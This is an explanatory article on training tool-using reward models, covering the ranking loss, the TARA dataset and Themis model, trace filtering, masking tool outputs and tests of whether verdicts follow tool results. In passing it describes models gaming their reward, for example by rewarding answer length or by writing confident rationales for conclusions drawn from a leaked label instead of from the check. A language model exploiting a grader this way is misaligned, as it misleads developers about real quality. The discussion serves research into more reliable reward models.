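# Training reward models to use tools by imitating example tool calls

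## What a reward model is and why it might need tools

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a language model's answers or picks the better of two. Developers use it as a stand-in for human judgment. People compare a limited number of answers, and the reward model learns from their comparisons to score far more answers than anyone could read. Most reward models use only the text they are given, but some can also check an answer with a tool, such as a calculator, search engine, code interpreter or translator, before scoring it. One way to build such a model is to collect written examples of these checks, usually from a stronger model, and train the reward model to imitate them.

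### Learning from pairs

Reward models learn from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one of them labeled "better". The label can come from a person or, where the task allows it, from a program that tests both answers. The prompt is usually written x, the better answer y_w (w for "wins") and the worse answer y_l (l for "loses").

A plain reward model, the simplest design, gives a prompt x and one answer y a single score r(x, y), without writing out any reasoning or using tools. The standard way to build one is to start with a language model, which normally predicts the next token (a word or part of one), and add a small linear layer that converts the model's internal state at the last token into the score (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

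Nobody tells the model what number an answer deserves. The labels give only an order, so training needs a link between scores and orders. The standard link is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assigns each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that item i beats item j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e^r, and dividing top and bottom by the winner's term, gives

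P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, called the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Training looks for the weights that make the observed labels most probable, which is the same as minimising the average of this ranking loss over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

Suppose the model scores the better answer 2.0 and the worse one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, the probability σ(1.5) is about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. If the scores are swapped, the difference is −1.5, the probability drops to 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.70. Two equal scores give a loss of 0.69. The gradient with respect to the scores is also about four and a half times as large when the order is wrong, so training mostly corrects pairs that the model still misranks.

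Adding 100 to both scores would change nothing, since the formula uses only the difference between them. A score of 2.0 therefore means little by itself. The loss also depends only on the scores, not on how the model arrived at them. If longer answers tend to win in the training pairs, a model can lower its loss by rewarding length without checking the contents.

### What the scores are for

The best-known use of a reward model is reinforcement learning. A language model writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Another use is best-of-N sampling, which doesn't change the weights. The language model writes N answers to one prompt, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Developers also use reward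 models to compare finished systems.

Some training needs no reward model, because a short program can check a mathematical answer against a key. Open-ended chat has no such key, which is why *RRC* (2026), a study of how to turn the output of reward models into training rewards, concentrates on it. A reward model's mistakes matter more than an ordinary grader's, because the language model being trained learns to produce more of whatever scores highly. If the reward model overcounts the words in short poems, the language model will learn to write short poems.

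### Judges, with and without tools

A judge is a reward model that writes out its reasoning before it gives a score or picks an answer. In the basic version, a developer gives an existing language model judging instructions, the user's prompt and two answers, and asks it for an explanation followed by a choice. Developers can also train a model to judge. *RRC* uses the same dataset, about 40,500 preference pairs with written human feedback, to train both a plain reward model and a judge. The plain reward model learned only which answer won, while the judge also learned from the human comparisons, which served as its reasoning.

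A text-only judge can write out its reasoning but cannot call tools. Readers can inspect that reasoning, unlike a bare score, but this does not make the judge more accurate. Lambert notes that judges have tended to trail plain reward models on the benchmarks built to test them. You, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* that, however much it writes, the judge must decide from the fixed text it is given and what its weights already hold.

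A tool-augmented reward model can add to the information it is given. It chooses an action, receives a result, takes the result into account, and then either acts again or decides. Its output may be a written verdict, like a judge model's, or a number from a linear layer, as in Themis, the system that Li, Chai and colleagues (2023) presented in *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling*. They observe that people who label preference data also use a search engine or a calculator when a case is hard.

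### What the weights do not supply

Language models are surprisingly bad at counting. *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) gave 205 models increasingly long strings of identical items and asked how many there were. Wherever the data were sufficient to determine a model's limit, the model counted exactly up to some length and then failed within a narrow range of lengths. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 stopped counting correctly at 317. Extended reasoning used 224 times as many tokens but typically did not help, with a median change in the limit of zero across the 77 models that ran both with and without it.

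Identical items are an extreme case, because a note made halfway through can't be tied to any particular item. Models also miscount words in a text, even though words differ and should make it easier for a model to keep its place. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that models which reliably counted one word in a passage did considerably worse when they had to count several at once. They overlooked words in long passages and sometimes guessed instead of counting. Even a small chance of error on each word adds up over a long text. If a model has an independent 0.1% chance of a slip on each of 350 words, it finishes without one about 70% of the time, and if the chance is 1%, it does so only about 3% of the time.

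The same weakness affects judging. In *The Metanym Game* (Nordfors, 2026), language models graded one another's writing without tools or extended reasoning. One criterion was the length of a short template. Five judges reported word counts for the same template ranging from 79 to 120. The judge that reported about 120 words described the template as comparable in length to the reference text and gave it 6 out of 10, while the judge that reported 79 described it as noticeably shorter and gave it 4.

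Counting requires only the answer itself, but other checks depend on evidence that the text does not contain. A judge can read a piece of code and form an opinion, but the direct way to find out whether the code runs is to run it. Recent facts can also require outside evidence. An example from You and colleagues is a drug dosage that has to match current prescribing information, which may have changed since the model's training ended. Li and colleagues also list arithmetic as a weak spot. Arithmetic is the least clear-cut of these cases, because the strongest models of 2026 do hard mathematics well, but the reward models in this line of work are often small, and a calculator takes very little compute.

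Tools may also help with low-resource languages, which have little text to train on. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) searched a large archive of language-processing research and found 650 papers that mentioned LLM judges, of which 33 used them in multilingual or low-resource settings. Results in those 33 papers were inconsistent, and researchers tended to trust the judge too much, often without adequate checks by human speakers. A translation tool can put the text into a language that the model reads well, though the translation can introduce errors.

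### One judgment, written out

*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a prompt that asks for a poem of at least 350 words about the beauty and uses of eucalyptus trees. A text-only judge reports that the answer has 392 words and passes it, while a judge with a Python interpreter runs a line of code, gets 321 and fails it.

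The full record of such a judgment is a trace. Lightly paraphrased, the trace for the poem looks like this:

| Part of the trace | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | The answer is in verse and covers both the beauty and the uses of the trees. Its length needs a count. | Judge |
| Tool call | `response = "Where desert heat whispers …"` and then `print(len(response.split()))` | Judge |
| Observation | `321` | Python interpreter |
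| Rationale | 321 is less than 350, so the answer misses the required length. | Judge |
| Verdict | The answer does not fully follow the prompt. | Judge |

The observation is the text the tool returns, the only part of the trace the judge does not write. The rationale is the reasoning that connects observations to the verdict. In longer traces, the judge keeps reading everything so far, writing more reasoning and another call, and receiving another observation until it gives a verdict.

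Python's `split()` separates text at spaces and line breaks, so it counts a hyphenated pair as one word. Counting a few such pairs as two words each would not make up a shortfall of 29 words. A bigger risk is that the judge makes a mistake when it retypes the poem inside the call. If it dropped a stanza, the count would be too low and no error message would appear.

In a second case from Xu and colleagues, the model must choose between two answers to a prompt that asks for a letter to a friend, written all in capitals and using the letter O at least 40 times. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, works without tools and counts the Os in the first answer line by line. It counts an O in "MY DEAREST FRIEND", which has none, and then lists figures that add up to 26 but gives the total as 23. It counts 20 in the second answer. It concludes that both answers fail and prefers the second because it wrongly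 takes 20 to be more than 23. A version of the same model trained to use Python runs code that counts 58 and 60 Os and shows that the second answer is not all in capitals, so it picks the first.

### Imitation and trial

To judge this way, a model has to learn when a check is worth making, which tool to call and how to use the result. Supervised fine-tuning teaches this from finished traces by adjusting the model's weights to make each token more probable given the tokens before it. Reinforcement learning has the model generate its own traces and rewards those that end in the correct verdict.

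Here the reward model is the pupil, whereas in chatbot training it is the grader. For a trace with tokens τ_1 to τ_n, the loss in supervised fine-tuning is

loss = −Σ log f(τ_i | x, answers, τ_1 … τ_(i−1)),

where f is the probability that the model assigns to the next token. This is the ordinary loss of language-model training, except that, as Lambert explains, developers leave the tokens of the prompt out of the sum. The model learns to write the judgment and gets no credit for predicting the question. Developers can also combine the two methods, as Xu and colleagues did in one version of their system, TIR-Judge.

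The example traces usually come from a teacher, a stronger model that writes them. Developers often apply verdict filtering to its output, keeping a trace only if its verdict agrees with the known label. Suppose a teacher drops two stanzas while copying the eucalyptus poem and gets a count of 250. Its verdict is still "too short", which agrees with the label, so the faulty trace goes into the training set along with the correct one. It therefore matters whether the filter selects sound traces, whose checks support their verdicts, or merely traces with correct verdicts.

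The reward model learns to make judgments by imitating the examples that pass the filter, including the teacher's needless tool calls, clumsy code and misread results. Experiments are needed to show how much these flaws limit the trained model and whether more or better examples fix them.

It is also unclear where tools improve a reward model's judgments. A code interpreter can count words to check whether a poem reaches 350. It can't determine which of two poems is better, which is what Lambert asks about two short poems on an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots. Many preference pairs are of this second kind. To justify the extra computation, a reward model with tools has to judge the checkable pairs better without getting worse at the others.

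## How example tool calls are written

Supervised fine-tuning needs thousands of finished traces, and ordinary preference data contains none. It records a label for each comparison, and sometimes a comment, but not the search query a person typed or the sum they checked, so someone has to write those steps. For reward models, this began with TARA, the Tool-Augmented Reward Dataset, which Li and colleagues presented together with Themis at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2024. TARA has 13,604 training items and 1,469 test items. Each item has a question, a right answer and a wrong answer, and the traces use one or more of seven tools to check the answers.

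### Earlier imitation of tool use

Researchers were teaching language models to use tools by example before TARA. WebGPT, which OpenAI built in 2021, learned to answer questions with a web browser partly by imitating people's browsing sessions. ReAct established the usual format for traces, which alternates reasoning with actions. Toolformer used only a handful of human-written examples per tool to guide the model in inserting tool calls into ordinary text. Its developers then kept the calls whose results made the following words easier to predict. *ToolRM* (2025), a study of reward models for tool use, notes that systems trained on curated traces often struggle with tasks unlike those in the examples.

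These systems used tools to produce an answer. A reward model has to check an existing answer that may be wrong, so its examples must include answers that fail the check as well as answers that pass.

### The TARA pipeline

Li and colleagues started with questions and right answers, most of them from existing datasets. A preference pair also needs a worse answer, which such datasets usually lack. To get one, the researchers gave GPT-4 a question with its right answer and asked for a wrong answer that was hard to tell from the right one.

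A second instance of GPT-4, the tool agent, received a question and one answer. It wrote a thought about whether the answer needed checking and with which tool, then wrote the tool call with its arguments. People ran the tool and recorded what it returned. A third instance, the rationale agent, read all of this and wrote the reasoning that leads to a judgment. A filter then removed malformed traces.

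Interrupting the language model partway through a trace is important because a model that writes the whole trace in one go can invent the tool's output. In TARA, GPT-4 wrote the thought, the call and the rationale, and a real tool supplied the observation. The text of a trace contains no score because Themis's linear layer produces it.

The questions came from very different places:

| Task | Questions and right answers | Wrong answers | Training items | Test items |
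|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | GSM8K, grade-school word problems | GPT-4 | 877 | 154 |
| Code | HumanEval and MBPP, short programming tasks | StarCoderBase, a code-writing model | 486 | 189 |
| Translator | MLQA, questions in seven languages | GPT-4 | 1,682 | 300 |
| Google Search | WebGPT comparisons, pairs of answers ranked by people | The less preferred answer | 3,932 | 134 |
| WikiSearch | Natural Questions, real Google queries | GPT-4 | 5,399 | 284 |
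| Calendar | Templates | Altered right answers | 320 | 166 |
| Weather | Templates and a weather service | Altered right answers | 476 | 158 |
| Multi-Tools | Templates combining Calendar and Weather | Altered right answers | 432 | 144 |

The test column adds up to 1,529, which is 60 more than the stated total. The error is probably in the Calendar row. Changing its 166 items to 106 gives the stated total, and 106 also fits most of the Calendar accuracies in the paper. For example, 67 out of 106 is 63.21%, and no whole number out of 166 gives that percentage.

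The mix of tasks also differs between training and testing. The two search tasks make up 69% of the training items but 28% of the test items (counting 106 for Calendar), while the share from the three template tasks rises from 9% to 28%. An average over all test items therefore gives the template tasks about three times the weight they have in training.

### A Weather item from template to trace

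For the Weather task, Li and colleagues took common city names from Wikipedia, a list of dates, and seven quantities: overall weather, temperature, precipitation, humidity, wind speed, visibility and UV index. They wrote a seed question and a seed answer with blanks for the city, date and quantity, and had ChatGPT reword them. They then went through the combinations, filling in the blanks and getting the values from a weather service. They put the true value in the right answer and an altered value in the wrong one.

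If the service returns 64% for the humidity in New York on June 22, 2023, a trace for the wrong answer might look like the one below. The city, date and sentence patterns come from TARA's lists, but the readings and the wording of the trace are illustrative.

| Part | Text | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What is the humidity in New York on 2023-06-22? | Template |
| Answer | The humidity in New York on 2023-06-22 is 41%. | Template, with an altered reading |
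| Thought | I need the Weather tool to verify this answer. | Rule |
| Tool call | Weather: New York, 2023-06-22 | Rule |
| Observation | Humidity: 64% | Weather service |
| Rationale | The tool reports 64% and the answer gives 41%, so the answer is incorrect. | Written after the observation |

Rules generated both the questions and the calls for the three template tasks. This is easy because the question already contains the city and date that the service needs. A Multi-Tools question asks for the weather some number of days after a given date. Its trace starts with a calendar call, which returns the date used in the weather call.

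The trace for the right answer can reuse the same thought, call and observation. Only the rationale has to change, because the reading in the answer matches the one the tool returned.

### When the tool supplies the label

The right answer in this item is labeled correct because the weather service returned 64%. When Themis judges the item, it queries the same service for the same city and day, and it gets 64% again as long as the records haven't changed. The model only has to copy the city and day into a call and compare two numbers.

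If the service was wrong and the humidity was really 41%, the label would favor the false answer, the observation would match the label, and a model that followed the tool would be scored as correct. Success on Weather items shows that a model can write a well-formed call and read the result, which a reward model needs to do, but it can't show that the tool makes judgments more accurate, because the label comes only from the tool.

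Other tasks have this problem to a lesser degree. Date arithmetic has one right answer, and any working calendar returns it, so a Calendar label is trustworthy even though it comes from a tool. In the Code task, the wrong programs are ones that fail the dataset's tests, so running the same tests again would reproduce the label, but passing them is also much of what people want from a short program. Natural Questions links its queries to Wikipedia pages, and the WikiSearch tool searches Wikipedia, so the label and the evidence share a source, although the search still has to find the right page. Google Search has the problem least, because its labels record which of two answers people preferred, and no web page contains that information.

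Automatic labeling has continued on a larger scale. *OpenReward* (2025) reports collecting more than 30,000 labeled pairs without human supervision for OpenRM, a tool-using reward model for long answers. In any such pipeline, it matters whether the labels depend on the same source that the reward model will later consult.

TARA's fixed lists make the Weather task narrower still. Training and test questions draw on the same lists of cities, dates and quantities, and Li and colleagues don't mention holding back any cities or dates for testing. The dates they print all fall between June 19 and June 28, 2023, and the list of cities includes Mexico, which is a country. A real user is more likely to ask whether to take an umbrella to Bath tomorrow. Multi-Tools items give some practice with relative dates such as "tomorrow", but no template teaches a model how much rain justifies an umbrella.

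Repetition may also explain why a plain reward model with no tool picked the right answer in 86% of the Weather test items when trained on that task alone. The model was based on Vicuna-7B, the small open model that Themis also starts from. Its earlier training is very unlikely to have included the humidity in Aleppo on a particular day in June 2023, so without other clues it should have been right about half the time. It may have learned which readings are plausible, or memorized values from training items about the same city and day.

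### Wrong answers written by a model

When GPT-4 writes the wrong answers, its punctuation and sentence structure might differ from those of the people who wrote the right ones. A reward model could learn these differences from the training pairs and use them to rank new pairs without checking the answers. To prevent this, Li and colleagues adjusted the wrong answers to match the right ones in punctuation, spacing and sentence structure.

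The wording or layout of the answers may still contain cues to which one is correct. Li and colleagues trained a plain reward model based on BERT-Large, a 2018 language model with 340 million parameters. After training on all of TARA, it ranked 145 of the 154 Calculator pairs correctly (94%). Such a small, old model probably didn't work through multi-step word problems. But it may have learned to spot totals that look wrong next to the numbers before them, so the result doesn't prove that the wording gave the answers away. One test would be to blank out every number in the answers and retrain the model. If it still did much better than chance, the cue would have to be in the wording or layout.

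The kind of mistake matters too. In one Calculator problem, Karlee has 100 grapes and 60 strawberries and gives each of two friends a fifth of each fruit. The answer being judged gives 60 − (2 × 12) as 34 instead of 36, so its total is 94 fruits instead of 96. Themis copies all the equations in the answer into the calculator, which shows that this one is false. Themis then gives the answer a low score.

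An answer could also leave out the second friend and calculate 100 − 20 = 80, 60 − 12 = 48, and 80 + 48 = 128. Every equation is correct, so a calculator would not reveal the mistake. If most of GPT-4's wrong answers contain arithmetic errors instead, a reward model trained on these examples would learn to check the arithmetic but not the reasoning. It would do well on the test items, which come from the same process, and worse on the mistakes language models make when asked for a correct answer.

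### What the rationale writer knows

Li and colleagues list the rationale agent's inputs as the question and answer, the tool calls, and the observations, but not the label. On that description, GPT-4 had to judge whether an answer was right without being given the label.

If the prompt had also revealed the label, the writer could claim that the search results contradict a wrong answer, whatever the results contain, and still end the trace with the right verdict. Agreement with the label would then no longer be a sign that the check worked, and filtering traces by verdict would remove almost nothing. A reward model trained on these traces would learn to write confident reasons for conclusions that came from the label, which it won't have when it judges new answers.

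Showing the label can also help. In the problem about Karlee, a writer that knows 128 is wrong has a reason to keep checking even though the calculator's result shows no error, and may notice the forgotten friend. That rationale would be correct and useful to learn from, and a writer without the label might have missed the mistake. Revealing the label could therefore yield more good rationales on hard items, but also more that only sound good. To separate them, someone has to compare each rationale with the answer and the observation.

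Deciding whether to show the rationale agent the label is hardest for the Google Search pairs, because people ranked two answers against each other while the agent saw one answer at a time. If both answers are accurate, an agent without the label may approve both, and the two rationales then give the reward model no reason to prefer either. An agent with the label would have to find some fault in the answer people ranked lower.

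A trace that Themis generated after training illustrates the difficulty. The question is why fight or flight is our defense mechanism when staying calm might serve us better. The answer explains the fight-or-flight response reasonably well but never discusses staying calm. Themis's rationale rightly notes this omission but then concludes that the answer is "incorrect", although an incomplete answer is not necessarily a wrong one. The low score that follows matches the label.

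In some traces the observation contributes nothing. Li and colleagues deliberately added examples in which the tool fails, and they dropped 1% of observations at random during training, so that the model would learn to cope with outages. In their illustration, the question is what the Chinese writing system is called, the answer is "Standard Mandarin", and the Wikipedia search returns an error. The rationale still gives a sound reason to reject the answer, which is that Standard Mandarin is a spoken language. A writer that knew this could have written the rationale without the label, but a writer with the label could have written the same text, so the trace alone doesn't show whether the writer had the label.

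*Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) uses an annotator model to write critiques of agents, which are language models that work through a task in several steps with tools. The critiques cover faults such as unnecessary calls, repeated calls without a new purpose and invented tool results. The annotation prompt also includes the instruction "Never mention the true answer," which is meant to keep the answer out of the text that the reward model will imitate. The instruction does not stop an annotator that has seen the answer from using it in its reasoning. Such an annotator could be harsher on a trajectory it knew had failed, and its critique would still look like an independent assessment.

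### What TARA's filter removes

Li and colleagues first removed traces with an invalid format. They then discarded any trace that had more than three interaction steps, lacked relevant function calls or had parsing errors in its execution results. They do not mention checking whether the rationale's verdict agrees with the label.

These rules mostly concern the form of a trace. A program can count steps and detect broken syntax without understanding the question. Only relevance requires some judgment, and the paper doesn't define it. The three-step limit also excludes long checks, such as one that searches separately for each of five claims in an answer.

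None of the rules would reliably catch a search that checks the wrong thing. Themis made this mistake on a question about why people still vouch for supply-side economics. The answer defines the theory and adds that consumers benefit from lower prices. Themis searched for a definition, found a match, and described the answer's accuracy as "unquestionable", but the search had no bearing on why people support the theory. The rationale also wrongly attributes to the answer a point from the search result, that lower taxes encourage people to work, save and invest. The trained model produced this trace, not GPT-4. But the trace has a valid format, one step, a plausible call and a readable result, so a training example with the same faults could have passed the filter.

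The rule against missing calls also discarded traces in which GPT-4 used no tool, perhaps rightly. Li and colleagues write that they mixed in data without tools to teach the model when a call is worthwhile, but the traces that pass this filter all contain a call. In the fight-or-flight case, Themis writes that well-established psychology needs no check, but then runs a Google search with an empty query, which returns a dictionary entry for the word "none". Training mostly on thoughts followed by calls might well produce this behavior.

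## What the training loss teaches, and whether the model heeds tool results

Themis has to learn two things from TARA's traces: how to write a check and its rationale, and how to score the right answer above the wrong one. Li and colleagues train it on both at once by minimizing

L_total = L_RM + α ( Σ_t [ L_tool(t) + β L_obs(t) ] + ω L_rationale ).

L_RM is the plain reward model's ranking loss, except that Themis reads a trace before it gives each score. The other terms are next-token losses on parts of the trace. L_tool(t) covers the thought and the call in step t, L_obs(t) covers the text the tool returned in that step, and L_rationale covers the reasoning at the end. The weight α, which Li and colleagues set to 1, controls how much the text counts relative to the ranking. β and ω are switches set to 0 or 1.

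The reward model has two output layers on the same network. An ordinary language-model head generates the thoughts, tool calls and rationales, and a feed-forward layer produces the score at the end of the trace.

Setting α to 0 removes all the text terms and leaves only L_RM, so Li and colleagues treat the plain reward model as a special case of Themis. Strictly, the plain reward model also requires removing the trace from the input, because a model trained on GPT-4's finished traces with α at 0 would learn to score with a tool's help but would not learn to call one.

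The ranking loss also affects how Themis processes a trace, because its gradient flows back from the score through all the preceding text, including the observation. So even when β is 0 and the model isn't trained to predict tool results, it can still learn to use them.

The formula doesn't specify whether the token losses are summed or averaged. A 100-token trace with a loss of 0.5 per token contributes 50 if the losses are summed and 0.5 if averaged. The ranking loss for two equal scores is 0.69, so with α at 1, summing would let the text loss dominate training.

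### One trace under each setting

In the Weather item from the previous section, the answer gives New York's humidity as 41%, but the weather service returns 64%. The table shows which parts of the item's trace contribute to the loss. "Read" marks text that the model receives as input but is not trained to predict. The last column applies the rule Xu and colleagues use for TIR-Judge, which outputs its verdict as text.

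| Part of the trace | Plain reward model (α = 0) | Full Themis | β = 0 | ω = 0 | TIR-Judge's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | Read | Read | Read | Read | Read |
| Thought and call: "Weather: New York, 2023-06-22" | Absent | Trained | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Observation: "Humidity: 64%" | Absent | Trained | Read | Trained | Read |
| Rationale: "The tool reports 64% …" | Absent | Trained | Trained | Read | Trained |
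| Score or verdict | Ranking loss | Ranking loss | Ranking loss | Ranking loss | Trained as text |

The word "Humidity" and the percent sign appear in every observation of this kind, so a model soon learns to predict them, but the number is harder to predict. If the model gives "64" a probability of 2%, the loss on that token is −log 0.02, or about 3.9. To lower this loss, the model can memorize the reading for that city and day, guess it from the climate, or infer it from the answer it is judging.

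The hint is useful because a right answer contains the number the tool will return. If every pair supplies one trace for each answer, a model that can't tell which answer is right can put half its probability on the answer's number, and its loss on that token is then only 0.69 in half of the traces. To do better, it has to work out whether the answer is right before seeing the tool's output. A plain reward model has to do the same thing, so the observation loss partly trains Themis to judge without its tools.

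Unlike the observation loss, which rewards the model for predicting the observation, the rationale loss rewards it for reading the observation. When the model writes "The tool reports 64%", the number is already in the trace, so copying it brings the loss on that token close to zero.

### Predicting tool outputs or masking them

Xu and colleagues exclude the Python interpreter's output from the loss in both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, because the model might otherwise overfit by memorizing outputs. In the eucalyptus poem example, training on the tool's output would reward a model for guessing "321", the number the call is meant to find.

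Leaving tokens out in this way is called masking. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to query databases, describes the mechanism. Every token gets a mask value m, which is 1 if the model wrote the token and 0 if a tool returned it. Applied to supervised fine-tuning, the loss becomes

loss = −Σ m_i log f(τ_i | x, answers, τ_1 … τ_(i−1)).

Masked tokens remain in the context, so the model can still base its next step on them. *ReToolSQL* warns that an unmasked loss would reward memorizing the rows of a particular database.

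*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, says training should always mask out tokens the model didn't write, including in supervised fine-tuning. It recommends having the program check that the mask is as long as the token sequence, contains only zeros and ones, and has at least one 1. A mask of all ones would pass these checks and still train the model on every observation, so a developer also needs to confirm that the zeros fall on the tool's output.

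The case for masking is stronger in reinforcement learning than in imitation. Reinforcement learning makes the tokens of a successful trace more likely and those of a failed trace less likely. Without a mask, a correct tool output in a trace with a wrong verdict would become less likely, although the model had no control over it. *Tool-Star* (2025) removed the mask during reinforcement learning on a 3-billion-parameter model with several tools, and the reward quickly collapsed to −1. Earlier work with a single tool had not found such a collapse. In supervised fine-tuning, the target is always text that a tool really returned, so predicting it is a coherent task, but the model may learn to recall things it should look up.

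### What happened when Themis stopped predicting outputs

Li and colleagues tested the terms of their objective by switching β or ω to 0 and retraining. These are the accuracies, in percent, of models trained on all of TARA's tasks together:

| Task | Full Themis | No observation loss | No rationale loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Tools | 99.31 | 73.51 | 68.72 |
| Google Search | 64.92 | 62.69 | 63.43 |
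| WikiSearch | 93.31 | 94.37 | 92.54 |
| Translator | 90.91 | 91.47 | 88.74 |
| Calculator | 98.05 | 98.05 | 96.75 |
| Code | 99.47 | 99.47 | 98.94 |
| Weather | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.37 |
| Calendar | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Average over all items | 93.31 | 90.90 | 89.31 |

Most of the benefit of the observation and rationale losses comes from the two-step Multi-Tools questions, which make up about a tenth of the test items. Without the observation loss, accuracy on these questions falls by 25.8 points, which would alone lower the average by 2.5 points. The average falls by only 2.4, so the other seven tasks together do very slightly better without this loss. Multi-Tools also accounts for three of the four points that the average loses without the rationale loss.

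On Multi-Tools, both reduced versions of Themis did worse than the plain reward model, which ranked 81.25% of the pairs correctly with no tools. The two-step traces seem to have misled the scoring, because accuracy should have stayed near that level if the missing terms had only made the tools less useful.

When Li and colleagues trained a separate model for each task, dropping the observation loss lowered the average from 94.23% to 90.23%. Multi-Tools again fell, from 99.31% to 80.56%, but Google Search also fell, from 76.12% to 64.48%. In the mixed setting, the difference on Google Search was only about three of 134 items. They report one figure per setting, without repeated runs, so the Google Search drop could be partly chance. The Multi-Tools drop is larger and appears in both settings.

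There is no sign that the observation loss helps outside TARA. Li and colleagues also tested Themis on 150 pairs from HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless chat. Full Themis got 55.00% right, and the version without the observation loss, which was not trained to predict tool outputs, got 55.83%. After further training on 500 HH-RLHF items, the figures were 70.00% and 71.67%. These gaps amount to a few pairs at most.

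### Why predicting outputs might have helped

The observation loss may have made Themis memorize facts from the templates. The training and test questions share the same short lists, and the observation loss rewarded Themis for recalling the readings on each of up to five passes through the training data. Themis could then have recognized a false reading in a test item even if its tool calls had gone wrong.

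The Weather results complicate this explanation. Weather questions use the same kinds of facts, yet Themis ranked every Weather pair correctly without the observation loss. For the explanation to hold, memorized readings must matter only when the trace lacks the right one. That could happen in a Multi-Tools item if the model miscopied the calendar's date into the weather call and got the humidity for the wrong day. Accuracy below the plain reward model's would fit this failure, since the observation would contradict right answers.

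Another possibility is that Themis wrote the observations itself during testing, in which case a version not trained to do so would naturally do worse. A program could instead have called the real tools or inserted stored results. Li and colleagues don't specify where the observations in the benchmark runs came from, but they discuss network delays and failed calls, and the dictionary entry for "none" that Themis received after an empty query looks like the result of a live search. The perfect Weather score also counts against self-written observations, because a model not trained to predict readings would be unlikely to invent 158 useful ones.

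That argument holds only if β = 0 removed all training on observations. Li and colleagues mention in an appendix that they also trained Themis to predict the "entire context" of good samples, a step that does not appear in their formula. If this context included tool outputs, the version without the observation loss may still have had some training on them.

*Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't rely on memorized facts. It compares agents that work in a computer terminal, some trained by supervised fine-tuning to predict both their commands and the terminal's replies, and others to predict only the commands. The agents trained only on commands became worse than the original model at predicting the terminal's output. Those trained on both became better at predicting error lines and other content as well as the fixed header that begins each reply. They also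 did better in the reinforcement learning that followed, and kept more variety in the later parts of their commands, where file paths and options usually appear.

In Themis, predicting the calendar tool's output could likewise have taught the model what a valid date looks like and how to use it in the next call. Nobody has tested this on a reward model. Such knowledge is also more useful to a terminal agent that must explore than to a judge that makes one or two calls.

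Simple experiments could separate these explanations. If memorization is responsible, the benefit of the observation loss should disappear on cities and dates absent from training. If the second call is the problem, the model trained without the observation loss should send more wrong dates to the weather service. If the correct observations were inserted into both models' traces, any remaining gap would have to come from how the models read them.

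### Testing whether the verdict follows the observation

Ablations measure whether a part of the training improves accuracy, but they don't establish that a given verdict depends on what the tool returned. Part of a tool-using judge's advantage can come from checking answers methodically. For example, *AgentV-RL* (2026), a verifier for mathematics, improved substantially on its base model without any tools, and adding a Python interpreter improved it further.

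Feedback can also influence a model's answers even when accurate feedback doesn't improve them. *See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) let models mark up an image while reasoning about it, and returned either an accurate drawing or a misleading one. On questions about the attributes of objects in 3D scenes, Gemini 3.5 Flash was right 94% of the time with no drawings, 91% with accurate ones and 75% with misleading ones.

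To test whether a reward model relies on its tool, an experimenter changes the observation while keeping the question and answers fixed, then checks whether the verdict changes accordingly. In the humidity item, one answer says 64% and the other says 41%. If the experimenter changes the observation from 64% to 41%, a model that relies on its tool should prefer the second answer. A model that relies on memory or on the wording of the answers will still prefer the first.

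Li and colleagues ran a version of this test by altering the tool results for items that Themis had ranked correctly. In their example, the question is about the weather in New York on June 24, 2023, and the right answer and the observation are both "Sunny". They changed the observation to "Raining", which makes the "Sunny" answer wrong. They report that accuracy fell only marginally, but they don't give a figure or say how many items they changed or from which tasks.

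This is decent evidence that the observation can change Themis's score, at least when a single word determines which answer is right. It also makes pure memorization less likely, since a model that had only memorized that the day was sunny should have kept its high score for "Sunny".

Changing the observation doesn't always reverse the correct ranking, however. Accuracy on TARA depends on which of two answers the model ranks higher. Changing the observation to "Raining" makes the right answer false, but if the other answer said "Cloudy", it would be false too, and neither ranking would be correct. Replacing the observation with the value in the wrong answer, as in the humidity example, avoids this. Li and colleagues also write that they "adjusted its states", which could mean that Themis wrote a new rationale or that they edited the old one. If they edited it, the score may have followed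 the edited rationale instead of the observation.

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter version of the test, with tasks in which a fixed rule turns a model's intermediate work into a decision. In one task, the model marks a student's chemistry answer against a true-or-false checklist and adds up the points. The researchers then change an entry in the checklist and ask for the grade again. On average across 12 models, the grade fits the model's own checklist 63% of the time, and fits both before and after the change 46% of the time.

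The difference comes from cases where the grade agreed with the checklist but did not reliably depend on it. The gap was much larger on a fact-checking task, where Qwen3-8B fell from 72% to 31%. Models could often reach the verdict on that task without a checklist. A reward model can likewise often judge TARA's Weather items without a tool, since a plain reward model ranks more than four in five of them correctly. *Breaking the Chain* edited text that the model had written itself, and a model may treat its own text differently from a tool result. The gap largely disappeared when the model passed its checklist to a tool that calculated the decision.

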